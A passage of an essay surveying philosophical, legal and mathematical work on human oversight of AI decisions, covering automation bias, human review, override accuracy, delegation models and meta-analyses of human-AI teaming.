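The doctor does better than the system if she can confirm more than ten of the 18. The loss from null deference therefore depends on how many of the system's findings a person can see for herself once she knows where to look.

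Checking also takes time. *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning*, a study of trainee mathematics teachers, counted reliance on AI as warranted only when the trainee could give a reason that didn't rest on the AI's own confidence. That standard is reasonable for a lesson plan, which a teacher can read through the evening before. In the clinic, the system also flags 81 healthy patients whom the doctor had cleared, so she must recheck 99 scans to find the 18 ill patients, which takes sixteen and a half hours at ten minutes each. If she has time for only 33 scans, chosen at random, about six will be from ill patients. If the evidence is visible in half of those, she will confirm about three and still miss 17.

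She may also be unable to ignore the system's output. After seeing "70%", she may take a faint smudge for a tumour and sincerely believe that she relied only on the smudge. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests that a chatbot's humanlike language also encourages people to rely on the text instead of verifying the facts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for cases in which an output replaces the user's judgement when it should support it. But people don't always defer to the output, and in one randomised admissions trial the scores barely changed decisions.

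A clinic that wants null deference would still be unwise to show doctors a risk score and tell them to disregard it. It could instead hide the score and mark only the place on the scan that deserves another look. If the system produces only a risk score, there is no place to mark, so the clinic would have to withhold the output and accept the ten extra missed diagnoses.

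## The argument for a human final say with a real power to refuse

A person with the last word can catch mistakes that an AI system misses, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect this argument to "wear thin" as the technology improves. A more durable defence of human authority has to hold even when the system is more accurate than the person who can overrule it. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself matters more than deciding correctly. But a judge sentencing a defendant or an official ruling on a benefits claim is deciding about someone else, so the reasons for giving them the last word must come mainly from what they owe to that person and the public.

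### Answering to the people affected

Suppose a benefits officer rejects a woman's claim because a program marked her as ineligible, and she asks why. The officer could answer that the program is usually right, but even if that's true, it gives her nothing about her own claim to dispute. Answerability is the duty to justify a decision to the people it affects, using reasons that bear on their case, which Jovchevski and colleagues call first-order reasons. The program's reliability is a second-order reason, which they think isn't enough on its own in high-stakes decisions, because the human is there to treat the output as something evidence can overturn.

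The argument must still allow officials to rely on instruments. A police officer who tells a driver that a breath test showed twice the legal limit has given him an answer, even if neither of them knows the chemistry. The driver knows what the test measured and can ask for a blood test. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it clearly outperforms people at something they can't verify. They mainly criticize people who follow an output despite having evidence against it.

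That is the strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, the user never checks. Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. When the software gave incorrect advice on simple cases, omission errors rose by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have revealed the mistake.

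As evidence for the strong form, they cite a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues. Players studied a partner's past choices and judged whether he would cooperate. Among players who thought he very likely would not, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

A sceptic could say that these players deferred for good reason, because they had little confidence in their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with the example of a loan officer who thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. An AI system rates her as high risk. He knows that its data contain too few people with incomes like hers, but he follows it because it has generally done well. They call his deference biased, however unsure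 he was. This is convincing for the loan officer, who knows why the system is weak on this kind of applicant, but less so for the trust game, where some players may have reasonably assumed that the AI had information they lacked.

Jovchevski and colleagues treat the two forms of automation bias as different wrongs. The weak form is negligence, and the strong form, in which the person saw the evidence and ignored it, is a surrender of judgement. They do not rank the two, but they find an error caused by strong automation bias more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system. Although the harm to the patient is identical, their view makes more sense if the hospital had promised that a person would consider each case, because the patient then suffered a broken promise as well as a wrong diagnosis. Negligence breaks that promise too, and Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that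 their argument partly applies to the weak form.

### Democracy and the threat of algocracy

Everyone subject to a government's decisions has a claim to an explanation of them. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in making them. He doesn't mean that computers seize power, and officials in such a system may still sign every decision.

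Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses that store each item wherever there is space, so that a novel may sit next to a saucepan. Software records each item's location and plots a route for the worker who fetches it. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, but no worker could find anything without the software. He fears that public decisions will come to depend on software in the same way, as governments adopt one useful tool after another.

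Danaher argues that procedures for making public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Even if experts would govern better, the people they governed might be unable to follow their reasons. If a program selects likely tax evaders for audit, Danaher thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just know about the program. Secrecy laws often prevent this, and machine-learning programs may produce outputs that even their programmers can't explain.

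*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) questions the first premise. It distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from the people's authorisation, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems, and tests which one people care about. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with one that took account of their votes. The more influence they had, the more they would pay for it and the more faithfully they paid the tax. But most also expected, correctly, to find other people's choices acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to get the outcome they preferred. If that is generally true, people may not miss taking part in decisions when an algorithm already gives them what they want. However, the stakes in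 choosing a charity are low compared with decisions that could take away someone's home or send them to prison.

A constitution can require democratic authorisation for public decisions, regardless of what people prefer. According to Engel, German law normally allows only officials to exercise public power, and their appointments must trace back through the government and parliament to the voters. A program has no such appointment, so if an official approves everything it recommends, the decision traces back to the voters only formally.

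The program may also bring in values that no voter chose. Engel and his colleagues gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. All four were more willing than human participants to pull a lever to divert the trolley. Claude was very reluctant to push someone off a bridge or sacrifice one patient to save five, while the other three readily did both. An agency that let a language model settle such questions could change its policy just by switching suppliers.

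Danaher doubts that human review will solve the problem. Reviewers may be unable to understand the program, and if they rely on experts to explain it, the experts gain the power that Estlund worried about. But a reviewer can often reject an output without understanding the program. An officer who knows that a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital can cancel the penalty without knowing how the program weighs missed appointments. She can't tell from that one case whether the program treats a whole group unfairly, because that requires comparing many cases. A human final say therefore protects individuals better than it protects democratic control of the system.

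Citizens already leave most public decisions to people whose work they can't closely follow. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, calls this a "paradigm of deference" and thinks it has prepared people to let AI decide for them. Danaher sees today's reliance on experts as a compromise we should probably move beyond if we could. He also admits that blocking algorithms has drawbacks. Understaffed tax agencies would miss evaders a program could find, and some human officials are biased in ways a carefully designed program might avoid.

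### The decision-maker's own autonomy

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that AI advice can reduce a decision-maker's autonomy within her own field. That autonomy depends on competence, meaning that she can make informed judgements, and on authenticity, meaning that the values guiding her are her own.

Competence includes knowing when to distrust a tool. A radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding his breath during an MRI scan pauses the scan because she knows the image will be inaccurate. Most AI systems, as Lange also argued, give no such warning, so users have to rely on general claims about accuracy. Skills may also fade. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported that, as they came to rely on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and how to work unaided. Buijsman and colleagues also describe students who wrote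 shorter, more generic feedback on each other's work once their AI assistance ended. That comparison shows only that the assistance had helped. To show that it had damaged the students' skills, researchers would have to compare them with students who never had it.

It is hard to monitor whether AI advice is changing a person's values. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that the researchers had biased towards one side. Their posts tended to reflect the bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% noticed when it contradicted that view. A caseworker whose software constantly flags possible fraud might similarly become more suspicious of claimants without ever deciding to. She could still reject any recommendation,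 but she would be judging it by standards she had partly picked up from the software.

On its own, this is a weak reason to give professionals the last word. Patients don't owe their doctors interesting work, and Buijsman and colleagues agree that some losses of autonomy are harmless, such as a programmer's declining ability to write code without help. The loss matters more when others depend on the professional to notice when the system is wrong.

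### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be liable to face decisions of the same kind, an ideal they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a man of theft could one day be a defendant herself, and knowing this should make her see that she might have been in his position. An AI system can't go to prison, and they conclude that the law will be ready for robot jurors when there are also robot defendants.

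In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later argued that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replied that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, if the aim is to prevent needlessly harsh sentences, a legislature could lower the maximum sentence.

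Role-reversibility is also rather theoretical for many human judges. A wealthy judge is very unlikely to stand trial for benefit fraud and may find it hard to imagine. The idea is most persuasive for punishment, where mercy has a recognised place. Even in a courtroom, if a judge always imposes the sentence a program recommends and never considers the defendant's case, he gains nothing from the fact that she could be tried herself.

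### Doubts about requiring a human

Many governments have endorsed some right to have a human review important automated decisions, according to *The right to human decision*. Huq (2020) observes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction had precisely defined such a right. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that Huq examined the possible justifications for it and found each inadequate. Huq prefers a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

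His proposal has obvious appeal. If a program wrongly refuses 50 benefit claims in every 1,000, and officers who can overrule it wrongly refuse 70, insisting on the officers deprives 20 more people of money they need. But "better" needs a definition, because a claimant may reasonably care about getting an explanation and a chance to reply as well as about her odds. An agency could give her both the better odds and the hearing by letting the program decide first and a person hear appeals, provided that person has real power to change the result.

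Ben Green doubts that human overseers usually provide much protection. He argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by reassuring the public and reducing scrutiny of the algorithm, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt a flawed system and avoid responsibility for the harm. Without a human reviewer to point to, an agency might have to show that the algorithm itself was good enough.

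Green's argument is strongest against the mere promise of human review. It suggests that an agency shouldn't count review as a safeguard until it has evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes. It leaves open whether reviewers would be more effective with more time and better information. Even good reviewers can't make up for a program that serves the wrong goal, because they would have to reject nearly everything it produced.

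Reviewers can also take the blame for a system they barely control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator. For example, a hospital might require a nurse to approve hundreds of automated dosage changes per shift, then discipline her when one of them harms a patient. Although she formally made the decision, the people who chose the software and set her workload had more influence over what happened.

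Patients need someone who will answer for a decision, but naming the nurse as that person meets this need only if she could have decided differently.

### What a usable refusal requires

Suppose a program rules on 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects a mistake only if she has information that reveals it, has time to look, recognises the mistake, is willing to say so, and can make her refusal take effect. If each condition holds in 80% of the cases in which the earlier ones do, she corrects about 33 of the 100 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If any one condition never holds, she corrects none, even if the other four always hold, and the program has replaced her in practice.

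The power to refuse also lets her reject correct rulings. If she rejects 4% of the 900 correct ones, she adds 36 mistakes, slightly more than she removed.

The person with the final say needs some information from outside the program. NarxCare, which monitors prescriptions for controlled drugs, looks at a patient's entire history of buying medicines, and Buijsman and colleagues point out that this can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who talks to the patient can find out who the painkillers were for. If she saw only the risk score, she could still reject it, but she would be guessing, and most people in that position would probably accept it. A reviewer who reads only the program's summary of a file has the same problem, because the summary may leave out the fact the program overlooked.

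AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI for rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. The tool analyses hearing transcripts and other evidence and recommends a decision, which at least one human referee reviews. A one-hour hearing produces roughly 9,000 words of transcript, which would take more than half an hour to read. A referee who has only five minutes must take the tool's account of the hearing largely on trust. As with the analysts who used Lavender, whoever set the pace would often be at fault for the resulting mistakes.

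Even with the transcript and a free afternoon, the reviewer needs enough skill to see what is wrong with the recommendation. If she hasn't decided a case unaided for years, she may read the decisive passage, miss its importance and approve the recommendation. She may also see its importance but approve anyway because she trusts the program over her own judgment. Buijsman and colleagues warn that long reliance on AI can lower people's confidence in their own decisions. An agency could help reviewers keep their skills by having them decide some cases from start to finish without the program.

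Refusing must also not be much harder than agreeing. Under the Nevada plan, a referee who agrees with the tool signs the decision. One who disagrees has to revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation might be a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but it gives a tired referee a reason to sign when she is in doubt, and if every referee does that, the tool decides all the doubtful cases.

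Referees should still take care when they refuse, since bad refusals harm claimants too. The agency could also investigate a random sample of agreements, so that referees can't be sure of avoiding an investigation by signing. Jovchevski and colleagues report a study by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall accuracy.

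A power to refuse is real only if refusing can change the outcome. If a program stops a claimant's payments overnight and an officer reviews the decision a week later, the rent may be overdue by the time she restores the money. Anyone who refuses also needs a workable alternative to the program. Amazon's warehouse workers could ignore the software's directions, but they would then have no way to find the item. Similarly, a referee at an unemployment office may be free to reject the program's decision, but if the office keeps only enough staff for five-minute rulings, there may be nobody available to write another one.

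## Mathematical models of combining human and AI judgement

Even a reviewer with real power to refuse can make decisions worse. The benefits reviewer who rejected 4% of the program's correct rulings added slightly more mistakes than she removed. Mathematical models can help explain when a person and an AI system do better together than apart. These models all greatly simplify people, so their assumptions matter as much as their results.

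### Calibration and complementarity

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it rains on 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every day is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

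*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a calibrated forecaster as one who sorts cases into groups and gives every case the average for its group. A forecaster who gives every day the same 30% chance has put all days into one group. A forecaster with very fine groups would be hard to improve on. A doctor and an AI system can both be calibrated but sort the same patients differently, for example if the doctor uses symptoms and the AI system uses scans, so each may have information the other lacks.

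Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either would alone. If a doctor diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, an AI system 90% and the two together 88%, the system has helped the doctor, but the clinic would do better using the system alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a meta-analysis in which most studies found no complementarity. Human bias could explain this, but they prove that a problem would remain even if everyone were perfectly calibrated.

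### The no-free-lunch theorem

In their model, two or more agents each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a yes/no question is yes. An agent working alone answers yes if its probability is above 50% and no if it is below. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns all the probabilities into one answer, such as averaging them or trusting the most confident agent. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is always at least as accurate as the least accurate agent, whatever the mix of cases. This is a weak requirement, because a reliable rule can still be less accurate than the best agent. They prove that any reliable rule must always follow the same agent, except possibly when another agent is certain.

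Suppose a doctor and an AI system each assess 15 patients at hospital A and 15 at hospital B.

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Ill at hospital A | Ill at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |

At hospital A, the doctor gives ten patients a 0.9 chance of being ill, and nine of them are. She gives the other five a 0.4 chance, and two of them are. So she is calibrated, and by symmetry so is the system. Each judges 12 of the 15 patients correctly. The same is true at hospital B. But the rules for combining their estimates perform very differently at the two hospitals.

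| Rule | Correct at hospital A | Correct at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the doctor, or always the AI | 12 | 12 |
| Average the estimates, or trust the more confident | 11 | 13 |
| Answer "not ill" whenever they disagree | 13 | 11 |

Averaging 0.9 and 0.4 gives 0.65, so the averaging rule treats both patients on whom the doctor and the system disagree. This is a mistake at hospital A and correct at hospital B. The doctor and the system give the same pairs of estimates equally often at both hospitals, so nobody could choose the right rule from the estimates alone. They would have to know the joint record, meaning how often patients were ill for each pair of estimates.

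The proof constructs a set of cases that defeats any rule that doesn't always follow the same agent. Take the earlier doctor who puts the chance of disease at 30% and the system that puts it at 70%, and suppose the rule is to treat. Now imagine 79 patients:

- 21 are healthy and get exactly this pair of estimates.
- 9 are ill. The system is certain of this, but the doctor can't tell them from the 21, so she gives all 30 a 30% chance.
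- 49 are ill. The doctor is certain of this, but the system can't tell them from the 21, so it gives all 70 a 70% chance.

The doctor and the system are both calibrated. The doctor judges 70 patients correctly and the system 58. The rule wrongly treats the 21 healthy patients, so it judges at most 58 correctly, which is worse than the doctor and no better than the system. If the rule also goes against the system for some other pair of estimates, the same method produces cases where the rule does worse than the system and no better than the doctor. In an equal mix of the two sets of cases, the rule does worse than both the doctor and the system.

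The exception is a calibrated agent who is certain. When such an agent gives a probability of 100%, the answer is always yes, whatever anyone else thinks. A hospital could therefore let the system decide and have the doctor overrule it only when she is certain, as she might be if the scan had another patient's name on it. Being nearly certain isn't enough. If a calibrated system gives 100 patients a 95% chance of disease, about five of them are healthy, and those may be exactly the patients on whom the doctor disagrees. Certainty is also hard to establish from a track record, since a system that has been right 300 times in a row could still have an error rate of 1%.

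The theorem rules out a guarantee, but averaging may still work well in most real hospitals. The theorem also depends on scoring by the number of right answers. If the score is instead the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, averaging can never do worse than the worse agent. At hospital A, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.140 to 0.132, even though it gets one more patient wrong. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens when there are more than two possible answers.

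### Using the joint record

Groups can do better than their members if the members' mistakes are independent. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if three jurors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 78.4% of the time. But a doctor and an AI system may not err independently, because the same blurred scan could mislead both.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examine how a person can use an AI's estimates when she knows her own accuracy and can compare her estimates with the AI's, but has little evidence about how well the AI's track the truth. A scientist is in this position if she can ask a language model to predict the results of a thousand experiments but can run only a few. If she knew how her estimates, the model's estimates and the true results varied together, she could benefit from any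 information the model had and she lacked. Without this knowledge, she can still guarantee a lower average squared error, provided that the model's estimates are at least somewhat related to the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. She works out what she would expect the model to predict, given her own estimate, and if its actual prediction differs, she cautiously adjusts her estimate in the direction of the difference.

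If their errors do tend to go in the same direction, following the surprise may just add to her own mistake. Byun and Wilder show that she can then guarantee an improvement only if

γ < δ × (the share of the variation in her estimates that is noise).

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. If a fifth of the variation in her estimates is noise, δ must be more than five times γ. This condition is harder to meet when her estimates are better.

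Byun and Wilder tested GPT-5 and a smaller version of it on questions that people had also forecast. On a set with 7,383 human forecasts of future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. Some of this is probably unavoidable, since both people and AI tend to be wrong when something unlikely happens. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Telling the model to reason like a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.50 for the events and −0.34 for the experiments. The latter was the only negative correlation among 12 combinations of prompt and task, and even then the combined forecasts had only about 6% less squared error than the best forecasts based on the human ones alone.

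Another approach is to learn from outcomes. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a person lists possible answers and an AI edits the list. A doctor might list three diagnoses, and the AI could remove one or add a fourth. The method uses separate thresholds for removing and adding answers, so that it rarely drops a correct answer and often recovers one the person missed. In tests in several fields, the joint lists were better than those of the person or the AI alone. The theorem doesn't apply because the method uses past outcomes and produces lists. However, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) points out that people change their proposals in response to the AI over several rounds of suggestions, so a threshold based on how doctors behaved before such exchanges may be wrong.

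### When overrides help

A hospital that lets doctors override an AI system can use a simple test to find out whether this improves its decisions. If there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision, and overriding a right one always produces a mistake. Let *h* be the share of overrides that hit AI errors. Then

change in accuracy = (share of cases overridden) × (2*h* − 1).

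Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if *h*, the share of them that correct an AI error, is above one half. Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the doctor overrides it in 150. If 60 of her overrides correct errors and the other 90 replace right answers with wrong ones, accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

This doctor has considerable skill. She caught 60 of the system's 100 errors, whereas 150 random overrides would have caught about 15. If a hospital reported only that its doctors caught 60% of the AI's errors, the report would be true but would omit that their overrides left patients worse off overall. Improving on the AI's decisions also gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI were right in 990 cases and she still caught 60% of its errors, she would correct six decisions. To do better than the AI alone, she could then wrongly override at most five of its 990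 correct recommendations.

The threshold of one half assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. More generally, an override helps on average if

*h* > (cost of a mistaken override) / (cost of a mistaken override + cost of the AI error).

Suppose that missing an ill patient is nine times as harmful as treating a healthy one. A doctor who treats patients the system classified as healthy reduces harm overall if she is right more than 10% of the time, but a doctor who sends home patients it classified as ill must be right more than 90% of the time. If all 150 overrides were decisions to treat, the 60 good ones would prevent 540 units of harm and the 90 bad ones would cause 90. If all were decisions not to treat, the good ones would prevent 60 units and the bad ones would cause 810. The hospital should therefore count overrides in each direction separately.

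Byun and Wilder apply the same principle to investments. If a successful project pays 1 and any project costs *c*, investing is worthwhile only when the chance of success is at least *c*. Likewise, a clinic with the costs above should treat anyone whose chance of disease is more than 10%. If it had set its system to recommend treatment only above 50%, many of the doctor's successful overrides would only correct for that threshold, which the clinic could change without her.

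The test requires the hospital to know which decisions were right, but the hospital may never find out whether a patient it sent home was ill. The same difficulty arises with judges' overrides. When there are more than two options, the doctor may also replace one wrong diagnosis with another, so the hospital has to compare the correct diagnoses she adds with those she removes. Passing the test doesn't establish complementarity, because it compares the pair only with the AI, and the doctor might have done even better without the system.

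### When a good system makes people try less

The override test treats the doctor's skill as fixed, but she may stop examining patients carefully once she can rely on a good AI system. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask who should have decision authority if this happens. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior and a subordinate by having an AI system do the superior's research.

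Suppose a firm needs a supplier. With probability E, its AI system identifies the best one for the firm, which is worth 1 to it. Otherwise the system finds nothing. A purchasing manager can also research the suppliers, and she succeeds with probability *e*, which depends on her effort. She prefers a different supplier, which is worth 1 to her and α to the firm, while the firm's favourite is worth only β to her. If neither she nor the system finds anything, the firm buys nothing and gets 0. The firm's expected payoff is

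- if the manager decides: *e*α + (1 − *e*)E
- if the AI decides: E + (1 − E)*e*α

If the AI decides, the manager's research matters only when the system finds nothing, so the benefit of her effort is 1 − E. If she decides, her research also lets her choose her own favourite over the system's, which raises the benefit to 1 − Eβ. She therefore works harder when she decides, but in both cases she works less as the AI improves. In the simplest version of the model, *e* equals the benefit in each case. The table gives the results for α = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

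| AI's chance of success (E) | Effort if the manager decides | Firm's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Introducing a system that succeeds 40% of the time makes the firm worse off, even if the system is free, because the manager puts in less effort and the firm loses more from that than it gains from the system. This firm should do without AI until a system can succeed about 89% of the time, and then let the system decide. If the firm has to use a weaker system, it should leave the decision with the manager.

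Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI, according to who should decide and whether the firm would want a better system.

| Who decides | A better AI helps | A worse AI can be preferable |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Human | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is good enough that human effort hardly matters. With unreliable AI, the system makes the decisions, but the firm makes it less capable than it could be so that staff stay ready for the cases it can't handle. Augmentation AI suits staff who share the firm's aims and whose effort falls only a little as the system improves.

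Antagonistic AI is biased towards choices the staff dislike, which gives them a reason to do their own research. In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) gives the example of hiring managers who favour people who look like themselves. If the company introduces an unbiased system but leaves the managers in charge, they may read every application to argue for their favourites. They work harder, but the company doesn't get fairer hiring. Letting the system overrule the managers would reduce the bias but also their motivation.

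The model explains why the person who is worse at a decision might be the right one to make it. But its basic version omits the main reason for human review, which is that an AI can confidently recommend a bad option. In that version, the AI finds either the best option or nothing. The model also assumes that the manager is motivated only by her own benefit from the decision. A real firm could pay her for good research, or occasionally give her cases with known answers to check her attention. Either seems better than deliberately making the AI worse, particularly in a hospital, which would struggle to justify that choice to a patient the AI had misdiagnosed.

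### Deciding who handles each case

An organisation can send each case to either a person or an AI system, instead of having both work on every case. In a method called learning to defer, a program decides where each case goes. The best rule is to send a case to the human if her chance of being right on similar cases is higher than the system's confidence in its own answer. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where a model removes obviously prohibited posts and leaves ambiguous ones to people who understand the context.

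The program must therefore predict where the human does better, which becomes harder the more specialised her knowledge is. If it could predict all her answers, there would be little reason to ask her. The larger problem is that she may have information the program lacks. Suppose the program is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of scan. Doctors who have known the patient for years are right 95% of the time and other doctors 55%, and half of the patients have a doctor who knows them. If the program has only the scan, it will estimate that doctors are right 75% of the time and send them every case. Sending them only the patients they know would raise overall accuracy to 82.5%.

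The doctors can tell which patients they know, so they could choose which cases to hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy et al., 2025) studies this arrangement. A person looks at what she knows about a case and either decides it herself or hands it to an AI system, whose decision takes effect without review. The AI system substitutes for her only in the cases she selects.

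They found that the best system to hand cases to can differ from the best system overall. One of their numerical examples can be told as a story about shopping. The buyer knows which of four needs she has, and the AI agent knows which of four states the market is in. All 16 combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the most she should pay in each, in dollars.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
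|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Need B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Need C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Need D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Greenwood and colleagues measure mistakes by squared error, so the best choice for someone who can't distinguish several cases is the average of the correct answers. For need C, the buyer knows the answer is always $40. For the other needs, her best choice is $12, with an average squared error of 272. An agent designed to work alone would average each column and offer $14 for need A, $12 for B, $40 for C and $10 for D. It does better than the buyer on needs A, B and D, so she hands those to the agent and keeps C.

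Since the agent will never handle need C, its designer can leave that row out of the averages. The new agent offers $5.33, $2.67, $40 or $0.

| Agent | Average squared error alone | With the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Best standalone agent | 202 | 54.5 |
| Best agent to delegate to | 268 | 5.3 |

The second agent performs worse on its own but is about ten times better as a partner, so a company that chose between them by testing each alone would buy the wrong one.

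Finding the best agent means finding the best division of cases between human and agent. Greenwood and colleagues prove that no efficient method can do this for every problem, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Efficient methods exist for some simpler problems, such as when the right action is the sum of two independent parts, one visible to the human and the other to the agent. A designer can also release an agent, observe which cases people give it, retrain it on those cases and repeat. This sometimes settles on a poor division, but in simulations it often came close to the best. A company that tries to maximise how often people use its agent can end up with a far worse one.

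The model assumes that the designer understands the whole problem and that users know, for each kind of case, whether they or the agent do better. New users often won't know this, and their mistakes lead to larger errors when the agent is specialised. If the buyer hands over need C by mistake, the standalone agent's average squared error is 590, while the specialised agent's is 1,049. A company with many inexperienced customers might reasonably prefer the standalone agent, or program the specialised one to refuse purchases of that kind.

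## Laboratory experiments on how people weigh AI advice

Mathematical models of AI advice rest on assumptions about how people use it, and researchers have tested such assumptions in hundreds of experiments. In a typical experiment, some participants answer questions alone and others answer with an AI system's advice. In the more informative experiments, researchers also score the system on its own.

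### Averages across many experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

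On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. So the pairs did not, on average, achieve complementarity, which means doing better together than either does alone. The results varied a great deal with the task and with whether the person or the AI was better at it.

| Experiments | Human and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
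|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (such as writing) | +0.19 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 |

The gain for creation tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though it did differ significantly from the loss for decision tasks.

The human made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

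A rough calculation supports their explanation. It assumes that people and the AI made mistakes independently, and that the final answer was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. On those assumptions, exactly one of them was right for 36% of the birds, and participants must have sided with the right one in 86% of those cases. For the reviews, participants sided with the right one in only 60% of such cases, while always following the AI would have been right in 69%.

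Most of these experiments used older systems that classify or predict. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger update, covered only generative AI, such as chatbots, and drew on 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This suggests that newer systems are no easier to work with.

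The second figure is less certain. It comes from 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, a bias in this automated process probably would not reproduce a pattern that people had found by hand in different papers.

People and AI did better together when they divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, since researchers may have divided the work on tasks that were suited to being divided. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments in which people and AI divided the work, too few to support a conclusion.

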